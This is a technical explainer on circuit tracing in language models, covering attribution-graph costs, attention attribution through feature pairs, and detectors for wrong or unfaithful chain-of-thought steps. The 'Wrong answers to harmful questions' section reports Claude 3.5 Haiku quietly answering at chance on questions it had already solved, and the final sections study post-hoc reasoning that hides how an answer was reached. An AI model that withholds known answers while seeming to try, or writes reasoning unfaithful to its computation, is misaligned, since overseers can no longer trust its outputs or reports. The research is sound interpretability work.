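One example shows how a budget affects the conclusions researchers can draw. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered five. In the graph, Yang and colleagues found a direct route from the image to the output through features for a hand and for the number five. They found no feature for the number six or for six objects, and the logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. They suggest that the vision encoder may not represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the language model does not use it.

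The direct route is good evidence that the model associates hands with five. The absence of a feature for six is much weaker evidence, because the software ranks nodes by their influence on the likely outputs, and "6" was apparently not a likely output. A feature for six could be active on the image but affect "5" so little that the software never explores it or later prunes it.

A better way to look for it would be to trace the difference between two logits instead, such as "6" minus "5", which the library of Hanna and colleagues can do. This would prioritize features that push the model towards one answer and away from the other.

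Even that graph would include only active features. If another feature had suppressed the feature for six, the suppressed feature would be missing, however large the budget. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of attribution graphs and get around it by comparing pairs of prompts. They paired a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and studied the features that were active on at least one of the two. A suitable pair here would be a photograph of a five-fingered hand and one of a six-fingered hand.

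### Labelling costs more than tracing

After pruning, a graph in the vision study usually had fewer than 2,000 features. Finding the examples needed to label about 1,000 features took 20 H100-hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph.

For text models, researchers usually find examples for every feature in advance and reuse them for every graph. Yang and colleagues searched 28,000 images and 10,000 text sequences for examples of only the features in the graph they were studying. This saves a great deal of computing and storage if there are few graphs.

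Images provide fewer useful examples per token than text. A paragraph of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of useful examples because each token has its own context. An image has 256 tokens, but most images are too simple for every token to show something different. In the worst case, according to the researchers, a whole image provides no more information than a single text token.

Image tokens are also hard to interpret because the researcher can't directly see what a pooled image vector represents, as they can with a word. Yang and colleagues used the attention weights in the vision encoder's last layers to estimate which parts of the picture each vector came from. Making these maps for all 28,000 images took about two hours and 2 TB of storage, and the maps sometimes failed to show the relevant region.

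Adding a small set of images chosen for the prompt, 30 pictures of sea otters, made the features in the sea otter graph much easier to interpret and took almost no extra computation. However, a feature that activates on otters and on many unrelated things will look like an otter feature if the researcher mostly looks at otters. The larger, general dataset reduces this risk, so the chosen images should add to it and not replace it.

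### How circuit-tracer saves memory and time

Yang and colleagues used an extended version of the library by Hanna and colleagues, which expects the model to be on a single GPU. Apart from the budget, it saves memory mainly by leaving the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them. In the vision study, the decoder vectors for all 5.6 million transcoder features would take up about 28 GB at two bytes per number, while those for the features active on one image take up at most about 2 GB.

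With the decoders on disk, the library needs about as much GPU memory as the model itself. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The smallest setup they describe is a free online notebook with a 15 GB GPU, which can only run Gemma 2 2B.

More memory also makes the library faster, because it can run more backward passes at once. One backward pass on the vision prompt produces a gradient vector for every layer and token, roughly 46 MB in all. If the software holds all the gradients for a batch of 256 passes at once, they take up about 12 GB. For a 1,000-token prompt, they would take up about 45 GB. Longer prompts therefore make each pass slower and also force users with smaller GPUs to reduce the batch size.

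According to the library's documentation, Hanna and colleagues also let users move parts of the model to ordinary memory or to disk during the computation and choose a more compact number format. Both options save memory, but moving the data takes time.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had gone no higher than 2 billion. Gemma 3 27B is larger, but it runs only on the library's experimental backend.

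Hanna and Ameisen report that, on short prompts, the library takes a few seconds to build a graph for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. The graph for the image prompt took at least ten times as long as the graphs for the 14-billion-parameter version, although the model was smaller and the budget was the same. The main reason is probably the length of the prompt. One of the text prompts, "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", has perhaps 16 tokens, and the image prompt is more than 15 times as long.

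Fast graph computation makes it practical to study hundreds of prompts. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models plan ahead, for example by choosing "accountant" before they write "a" or "an". They computed a graph for each of 458 such prompts on each of five models, about 2,300 graphs in total. At 20 minutes per graph, this would have taken more than 760 H100-hours. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and increased the probability of "an". When the researchers switched off planning features like these, the models did worse on the prompts that needed "an".

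### The longest prompts in published graphs

In August 2025, the website Neuronpedia began to offer graphs for Qwen3 4B, but only for prompts of up to 64 tokens. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, says the limit was temporary and would rise after some memory optimisations. Longer prompts were also hard to display. Neuronpedia added a button that spreads out graphs with more than 16 tokens so that the user can scroll sideways, and Lin expected to need several more solutions for prompts with hundreds or thousands of tokens.

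Code is a natural use for longer prompts because each line depends on the lines before it. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed a separate graph for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B generated, to predict whether the line was correct. They used a budget of 8,192 feature nodes and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters (probably less than 200 tokens), though many ordinary functions are longer than that.

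The image prompts, at about 265 tokens, are longer than either of these but still short compared with what current models can process. The vision study allows a rough estimate for longer prompts. If the time per graph grows in proportion to prompt length and the budget remains 7,500, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 75 minutes on one H100, and a 100,000-token prompt about five days. The graph for the 100,000-token prompt would explore only about one in 22,000 of the active features.

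To explore the same share of features as in the image graphs, the budget has to grow with the prompt, so the running time again grows with the square of the prompt's length. The 1,000-token prompt would then take almost five hours. The 100,000-token prompt would take more than five years on one H100, or about two days on 1,000 of them, to produce a graph that explains a single output token.

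## Multiple-choice questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing why attention moves information

Freezing attention hides why the model attended to one token and not another, and this becomes a bigger problem as prompts get longer. In a ten-token prompt, a reader can often guess the reason because there are few tokens to choose from. If someone pastes in a long contract and asks a question about it, most of the task is finding the right clause, and the graph doesn't show how the model does that. A larger dictionary doesn't help, because the method takes the attention weights as given.

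The problem appears even in short prompts. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, features on the first "Sally" connect directly to the output. The model presumably attended to that word because it came after "Aunt" the first time, but the graph doesn't show this.

The researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the main path in the graph runs from features around the letter B to the output. The graph doesn't explain how the model chose B over A and C. The researchers found three features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that they matter, but the explanation of how they affect attention was largely conjecture.

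*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added the missing information to the graphs. Its method explains each head's attention scores through pairs of features and divides each edge among the heads that carried it.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

An attention head compares a query token, which receives information, with key tokens, which may supply it. The head multiplies the residual stream at the query token by a matrix $W_Q$ and the residual stream at each key token by a matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the two results is the attention score for that key token. The softmax function then turns the scores of all the key tokens into weights that sum to 1.

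Kamath and colleagues describe the method for sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. The autoencoders express the vector at each token as a sum of feature vectors, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the dot product then gives one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out this kind of expansion in full, and in simplified notation it is

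$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,w_{ij} + \text{bias terms}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q v_i)\cdot(W_K v_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the query token, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the key token, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their feature vectors, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. Kamath and colleagues also include terms for the reconstruction error.

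Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last token of the prompt has a "must answer a multiple-choice question" feature with activation 2. The token "1945" has a "correct answer" feature with activation 3 and a "year" feature with activation 1.

| Query side | Key side | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | Correct answer | 2 × 3 × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Bias | Correct answer | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
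| Must answer | Year | 2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |

The score for "1945" is 6.5. The other two years lack the "correct answer" feature and each score 0.2, so if the head attended only to the three years, "1945" would get 99.6% of its attention.

A token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If "1945" kept its score of 6.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and all the other tokens scored 0.2, its weight would fall to 35%. With 100,000 tokens it would be 0.5%. A list of feature pairs can therefore explain why one token scored well without explaining why the head attended to it instead of another. The method provides the pairs for every key token, including pairs that lower the score, but researchers have to search them by hand for the ones that explain this.

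Many models also use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key matrices depending on where the tokens are. The attention scores then contain positional information that is not in the residual stream.

### Dividing an edge among attention heads

Explaining a head's score is useful only if the head carried something important. An edge in a transcoder graph sums all the routes between two features, including those through chains of heads in successive layers. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. In a model with 32 heads per layer, for example, information can go through any one of the heads or bypass attention at each layer. Across ten layers, that makes $33^{10}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$, routes, even without counting the choice of intermediate tokens. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem, since their features also reach other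 tokens only through attention.

Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They tried features from sparse replacements for the attention layers, from autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs, and from autoencoders on the residual stream. They chose the residual stream because the errors of the other two build up across layers until error nodes dominate the graph.

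An edge between features in adjacent layers has one part that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\right) A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $s$ is the source feature and $t$ the target, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which head $h$ reads and writes information, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two tokens. Each term in the sum is one head's share of the edge, which the researchers call its head loading.

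The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so edges may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt at hand. A concept that persists through many layers presumably also needs a node in each layer, a repetition that cross-layer transcoders were meant to remove.

Sometimes the head loadings are the most informative part of the graph. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the features that led to the answer received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana". The small differences between these inputs did not explain the different answers, but the inputs were carried by different heads. Pairs of banana and yellow features raised the attention scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, and pairs of banana and red features did the reverse. When the researchers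 strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

### How many pairs there are

The largest CLT on Haiku has an L0 of 235 active features per token, so one head has up to 235² = 55,225 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. This is an upper limit because 235 counts features from all layers, and a head only receives features from the layers before it. The autoencoders also have their own L0. The total for a whole prompt is much larger, because every token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens.

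| Tokens in prompt | Token pairs | Feature pairs for one head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 28 billion |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 276 trillion |

Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, so computing every pair for a long prompt is impractical. Kamath and colleagues start from the graph instead. Each edge specifies two tokens and a layer, and the head loadings identify the few heads that matter for that edge. If five heads matter, about 276,000 pairs remain, and the software sorts them by size.

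The software can also add up all the pairs that share a feature on one side. The total for a query feature needs only one dot product with the complete key vector, so 470 calculations are enough to rank all the features on both sides. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting attention heads, computes these attributions in real time for any pair of tokens, with a dictionary of 10 million features. So the difficulty with a single edge is mostly in interpreting the results. Long prompts make this harder because they have more edges to explain and more competing tokens to compare.

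### What the method found in Haiku

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it, which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of 3–10% of the model's heads and changed nothing else. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get this effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when one stops attending.

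On the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B. Their attention scores came mainly from "correct answer" features on the key side, which interacted with the query side's bias, present on every prompt, and with features for having to give a multiple-choice answer. The heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to give a multiple-choice answer.

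To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs they also strengthened these features on option A or option C. The model's answer changed with these interventions, and they consider the mechanism confirmed. Because the interventions changed the features only on the key side, they test the claim about attention fairly directly, though on only one question.

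The graph shows how the model selects an option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with "end of World War 2" features on the question, but error nodes hide the connections between these tokens.

### Wrong answers to harmful questions

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents preliminary results from a larger test of the same mechanism. Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

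In 93% of cases the "correct answer" features were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to the correct option. This was because a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side interacted with "harm detection" features on the key side and lowered the attention score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The same refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

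Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This account is still incomplete. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Reconstruction error also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain. Even so, a graph with frozen attention would not have shown the main finding, that the model withholds an answer it has already identified.

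### Do "correct answer" features explain multiple choice in general?

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives a reason to doubt that models answer by marking the correct option as they read it. If the options come before the question, a model cannot do this, because later tokens do not affect earlier ones. The post compares the two orders on three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types where accuracy was at least 90% either way. Nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in both orders, so the post concludes that the models mainly use some other mechanism.

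The argument is sound for questions that come after the options, but shared heads are weak evidence about questions that come first. One head can respond to different features on different prompts, and the post acknowledges that a "correct answer" circuit might use the same heads. Luger and colleagues found such flexibility in one of Haiku's answer-selection heads. None of the ordinary text that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. The head also took part in sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers, using entirely different features each time. In each case, it matched content the model had marked as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. Computing the feature pairs for prompts with the options first would show which features the head uses there.

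### Open models and longer prompts

Most graphs for open models still freeze attention, including those that Hanna and Ameisen computed for Qwen3 in 2026. An alternative is to replace attention layers with many sparse units that are meant to be easier to interpret than heads, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these units with transcoders, and since April 2026 Neuronpedia has been able to generate graphs that use both for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each attention unit, the site lists the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score.

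Another approach is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo with a penalty on attention connections. Both models kept nearly their original loss while using less than 0.5% of the possible connections. The researchers then computed graphs for GPT-2 with a cross-layer transcoder. Explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query tokens than in the original model, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Dividing the edges among heads took minutes instead of hours, because the software could skip every inactive connection. However, the graphs describe the finetuned model, which may solve a task differently from the original. The researchers also finetuned GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens, and OLMo on sequences of 512.

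Long prompts remain largely unexplored, and an example from Luger and colleagues shows why they could be difficult. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". It did so because an earlier head had copied a Zambia feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Explaining one head's attention therefore required explaining another's, and a long document could require many more such steps. Luger and colleagues suggest studying long contexts in future work, for example to learn how a system prompt guides a model through a long conversation.

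## Circuit graphs of single reasoning steps: checking a chain of thought

Much of the long text a model processes is text it wrote itself. Current models often write a chain of thought before answering, and it can run to thousands of tokens. A developer may want to know whether each step is correct and whether the written steps actually led to the answer. Circuit tracing might help with both questions, but each graph explains only one output token. Two research teams have therefore computed one graph per step or sentence and trained a detector on the graphs.

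### Why one graph covers one token

After each forward pass of a language model, a sampling program picks one token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. An attribution graph covers a single forward pass, so sampling happens between two graphs. In the next graph, the new token is an input like any token of the prompt, and the graph doesn't show where it came from.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), which is 147. The model correctly wrote that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 instead of first adding 7 to 14, and ended with 105.

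A graph for the token "98" could show features for 7, 14 and multiplication. But "14" and the word "Multiply" at the start of the step are both inputs in that graph, so it wouldn't show how the model got 14 or why it multiplied too early. Features on earlier tokens can appear, because attention may carry their output forward, but the link through the sampled token is missing. Explaining "14" and "Multiply" takes two more graphs, which someone then has to join to the first.

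Even when a token is well chosen, its graph may explain less than the researcher wanted to know. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes graphs for the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to reconsider an answer. The features in these graphs capture what reasoning training changed in the model. Features that promote such words contributed most to "Wait", and their own input came mostly from the token embeddings. The answer that the model had just proposed, 70, contributed nothing meaningful. The graph therefore gives no evidence that the model had found an error in 70, although frozen attention may hide some of that token's influence.

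### The cost of tracing a whole answer

Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes per graph for a prompt with an image. At that rate, tracing every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought would take about 3,300 H100-hours. Graphs for very short texts take only seconds or minutes, so tracing a brief answer would take far less compute.

For a long answer, 3,300 hours is probably too low. The image prompt had about 265 tokens, while a token in a 10,000-token chain has 5,000 tokens before it on average. If the time per graph grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it should with a fixed node budget, the total is about 63,000 H100-hours, more than twice the higher estimate for training a CLT on Gemma 2 9B. Doubling the chain's length would quadruple the total, because it would double both the number of graphs and the average time for each.

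Building one graph per step reduces the compute by a constant factor. With 30 tokens per step, the 10,000-token chain would need about 330 graphs and 2,100 H100-hours.

### A detector for wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues first released their detector, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), in October 2025. It works in four stages:

1. The researchers train a per-layer transcoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 most active ones on every token.
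2. The model solves a problem in steps. For each step, the software computes one attribution graph at the step's last token, with the library by Hanna and colleagues and a budget of 4,096 feature nodes.
3. The software prunes the graph to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence and calculates a fixed list of statistics.
4. A gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up the votes of many small decision trees, uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

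The statistics fall into three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features, the number left after pruning, and how confident the model was about the next token. Node statistics summarise the features' activations and influence, the influence of error nodes and the number of features in each layer. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape and include its density (the share of possible edges that exist) and the shortest path from an input token to the output. Zhao and colleagues expected that a sparse, fragmented graph might indicate an error, because information had failed to reach the output.

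The classifier does not use the features' meanings. It could learn that wrong steps tend to have a very active feature somewhere, but not that the feature stands for multiplication. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that later detectors could check, for example, whether a feature for addition is active when the step calls for addition.

The graphs are also denser than most others in circuit tracing. With 128 active features in each of 32 layers, each token can add as many as 4,096 feature nodes, compared with 235 for the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The budget of 4,096 therefore equals the maximum number of features on a single token.

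### Problems, labels and scores

The method needs the internal activations of the model that wrote the reasoning steps, but existing collections of labelled steps contain only text. Zhao and colleagues therefore had Llama solve three sets of problems. Two contain computer-generated Boolean and arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators. The third is GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics word problems.

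For the generated problems, a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) judged each step, and a program checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value. The researchers kept only the steps on which the two methods agreed. On GSM8K they used only the judge. In a check on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the judge agreed with human annotators 84.1% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 87.3% of the time.

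Wrong steps are rare, making up 0.2% of the 126,624 Boolean steps, 1.2% of the 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the 8,737 GSM8K steps. The Boolean test set is a fifth of the Boolean steps, so it has only about 50 wrong ones.

The main measure is AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector gives 100. The table shows CRV's AUROC on each set after training on the same set, on a different one, or on all three. The last row gives the highest AUROC among ten other methods, which use the model's output probabilities or its raw activations.

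| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

CRV beats every other method when trained on the same kind of problem. Its result on arithmetic is strong, but not yet good enough for a developer to rely on. About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps would be wrong. To catch 95% of them, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct steps, or about 3,700, so only about one in 33 flagged steps would be wrong. On GSM8K, it would have to flag 80% of the correct steps to catch the same share of errors.

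Some of the comparison methods may also be weaker than they need to be. Zhao and colleagues trained two probes on the average of the model's activations over a step. The probes scored between 53 and 56, little better than guessing, and on two of the three sets they worked best on the token embeddings, before the model processes them. Probes have done well on other detection tasks, including the harmful-intent test at Google DeepMind, so a better design might narrow the gap.

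The detectors transfer poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic does worse on GSM8K than a simple logit-based score, although GSM8K problems also involve arithmetic. Two of the scores are below 50, meaning the detector ranked correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each kind of task has its own pattern of failure. A single classifier can learn several patterns, since one trained on all three datasets nearly matches the single-task detectors on arithmetic and GSM8K. The same scores would arise if the classifier had learned regularities in each dataset that have little to do with reasoning.

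### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues used the detector to repair the calculation that ended in 105. It flagged the step "7 × 14 = 98", and the most important statistics showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to a last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got 147.

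In a second example, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 instead of −41. It had treated the minus sign as an instruction to subtract 41 from −1. The researchers suspected that a multiplication signal was too weak. When they raised the activation of a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1.

On their conference poster, Zhao and colleagues present the first example as causal evidence that the method detects "more than a correlational pattern". The intervention is good evidence that the feature helped to produce the wrong word. A multiplication feature in the last layer probably raises the chance of "Multiply" directly, and without it "Add" became the most likely word.

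The repair is weaker evidence about the classifier. The classifier pointed to a high activation, but the researchers chose the feature by its meaning, which the classifier does not use, and they already knew which operation should have come next. Two examples can't show how often such a repair works, and Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, not a general solution. A stronger test would be to switch off the features behind the most suspicious statistics on a few hundred wrong steps and as many correct ones, then count how many answers changed in each direction.

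### Mechanism or correlation

Graph statistics could predict mistakes for reasons unrelated to what causes the mistakes. A longer problem, for example, gives the model more chances to make a mistake and also increases the number of features counted.

Of the statistics on the poster, the total number of active features most clearly separated wrong from correct steps on GSM8K, with averages 0.86 standard deviations apart. Since every token adds about 4,096 active features, this total is mostly a count of the tokens in the problem and the solution so far. The plotted values, from about 0.5 to 2 million, correspond to roughly 120 to 490 tokens. The budget of 4,096 nodes covers less than 1% of the active features in even the shortest of these texts.

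The researchers' labelling of the steps makes length more informative. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a chain, so a wrong step is always the last one kept. They also told the GSM8K judge to count introductory phrases as correct, which usually come early. Zhao and colleagues found a region of their statistics that contains only correct steps and interpret it as a sign of sound computation, but short introductory steps could also produce such a region.

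Other work suggests that a chain's length and the position of its steps matter. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that incorrect chains are typically longer than correct ones. It also analyzed which step properties a trained network relied on, and found that a step's relative position accounted for 55% of the importance in correct chains and 23% in incorrect ones.

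Length probably doesn't fully explain CRV's lead, at least on arithmetic. CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared only problems with the same number of operators. Removing all the global statistics, including the count of active features, lowered the AUROC only from 92.5 to 89.6, though some of the remaining statistics may also depend on length. Removing the node statistics instead lowered it to 88.3. Removing the topological statistics, which describe the graph's shape, had the smallest effect, lowering it to 90.9.

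Each graph is built at the last token of a step, where the logits are for the token that follows the step. The graph for "7 × 14 = 98" therefore explains what the model wrote after 98, not how it arrived at 98. Zhao and colleagues chose this position because they think the evidence of a failed calculation is most complete once the step is finished.

They also traced graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked. The AUROC was 86.0 on arithmetic and 70.3 on GSM8K, the latter within 0.2 points of the result at the default position. These graphs can't show how the model carried out the step. They may contain an early sign of the mistake, since the model's error in the multiplication example began with the first word of the step. Or the statistics may only reflect how far the model has got in a difficult problem.

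He and colleagues used the same method to check code line by line. They report an AUROC of 79.9 for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++, while the best other methods scored between 51 and 59. They instructed a judge model, GPT-4o, to mark every line after a faulty one as faulty, so later lines are more likely to be labelled faulty whatever they contain. The AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute this rise to richer internal activations in longer programs, but the labelling rule could also explain it.

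Detectors they trained on one programming language scored only 53 to 62 on another. They, too, corrected a mistake by changing a feature. The model had written a line in a binary search that could make the program loop forever, and when they switched off one middle-layer feature, it wrote the right line.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for images. It calculated statistics such as path depth and layer span for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers by Gemma 3 4B and found average differences, which are also correlational.

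To check for a length effect, one could pair each wrong step with a correct one at the same position in a text of the same length, and see whether the classifier can still tell them apart. Testing the mechanism would also require checking whether the graph accounts for the particular mistake, such as 98. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) ran this kind of test on circuits, the subnetworks that researchers extract to explain how a model does a task. Most of the circuits it examined reproduced the model's correct predictions much better than its specific wrong answers. A circuit can therefore look accurate overall while leaving out the computation that leads to an error.

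### A detector for unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought can be correct in every step and still not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. It may be post-hoc, meaning the model settled on an answer first and then wrote a justification, or it may be a spurious chain, in which each step sounds plausible but the steps do not connect properly to the question or the answer.

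In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (May 2026) try to detect both kinds by comparing attribution graphs with the written reasoning. Their method, CIE-Scorer, uses the Llama transcoders from CRV. It computes one graph per sentence, which includes only a few of the sentence's tokens.

To choose the tokens, the method first discards those with the lowest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it wrote them. It then tests each remaining token by replacing it with an alternative and letting the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. The token's necessity score combines two effects of the change, which are how much the meaning of the sentence shifts and how much the model's later predictions shift. After rescaling necessity $N$ and entropy $H$ to lie between 0 and 1, the method calculates the token's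 importance:

$$I = N\,(1 + \beta H)$$

In the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.5, so uncertainty can raise a token's importance by up to half. A token with a necessity of 0.6 and maximum entropy scores 0.9, ahead of a token with a necessity of 0.8 and minimum entropy, which scores 0.8.

The software keeps the few highest-scoring tokens that don't duplicate one another. It computes the graph backwards from the last of them and ignores features on all other tokens. This makes the graph much smaller, but the graph would omit the information that decided a sentence if that information came from a low-entropy token, such as a number the model had copied with confidence.

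The comparison with the written text takes three steps:

1. A small neural network turns each sentence's attribution graph into a vector. A second vector for the same sentence comes from the model's activations at layer 15, averaged over the sentence.
2. The method builds two graphs of the whole chain, one from each set of vectors. Each node is a sentence. Edges connect each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors.
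3. It calculates the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two graphs. This means matching the sentences of one graph to those of the other as closely as possible and adding up the remaining differences in vectors and edges.

The researchers train the networks on labelled chains so that the distance is small for faithful chains and large for unfaithful ones. They then treat a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

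They tested the method on four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The parts cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. The table gives the accuracy of the new method, of CRV and of the best method that doesn't use circuits.

| Test set | Subject | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Best method without circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
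| LogicQA | Logic | 69.0% | out of memory | 57.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| AQuA | Algebra | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio | Biomedicine | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

CIE-Scorer has the highest accuracy on all four sets. It also leads on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, but by a smaller margin of 1.4 to 4.2 points over the next-best method. The accuracy figures for the two circuit methods are all whole percentages, and most of the others are not, so the researchers may have scored the two groups on different numbers of chains. If the circuit methods had 100 chains per set, CIE-Scorer's accuracy lead on AQuA would be about three chains.

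The results show little about how much the circuits contribute. Shen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Choosing tokens by entropy alone lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, and choosing them by necessity alone lowered it by 6.5. But none of these variants drops the attribution graphs and keeps only the activations, which would test whether tracing is worth the extra computation.

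The method's "external" side consists of the model's own activations while it processes the text, not the text itself, so the method compares two summaries of the model's internal state. Training pushes the distances for faithful and unfaithful chains apart, so a larger distance for unfaithful chains shows that the detector works on its test data, but not that it measures a gap between what the model wrote and what it computed.

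Shen and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the distance is meaningful. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more with differences in the sentence vectors (0.58) than in the edges (0.22), while spurious chains correlated more with differences in the edges (0.61) than in the vectors (0.24). This fits the idea that a post-hoc step lacks support in the computation, while a spurious chain has the wrong connections.

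### How much token selection saves

Compared with CRV, the method reduced peak memory by 48–55% and the number of traced tokens by 62–69%. Running time fell by 68% on TruthfulQA and 47% on AQuA. Shen and colleagues give these savings only relative to CRV, so the percentages don't show how long a graph takes to compute.

The transcoders' high L0 may explain why CRV ran out of memory. A 1,000-token text has about 4.1 million active features, whose encoder and decoder vectors take up about 67 GB at two bytes per number. The model needs another 16 GB, which brings the total above the 80 GB of the single Nvidia A100 that Shen and colleagues used. Sparser transcoders would save much more memory than token selection does. With 10 active features per layer at each token, as in the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the vectors would take up about 5 GB.

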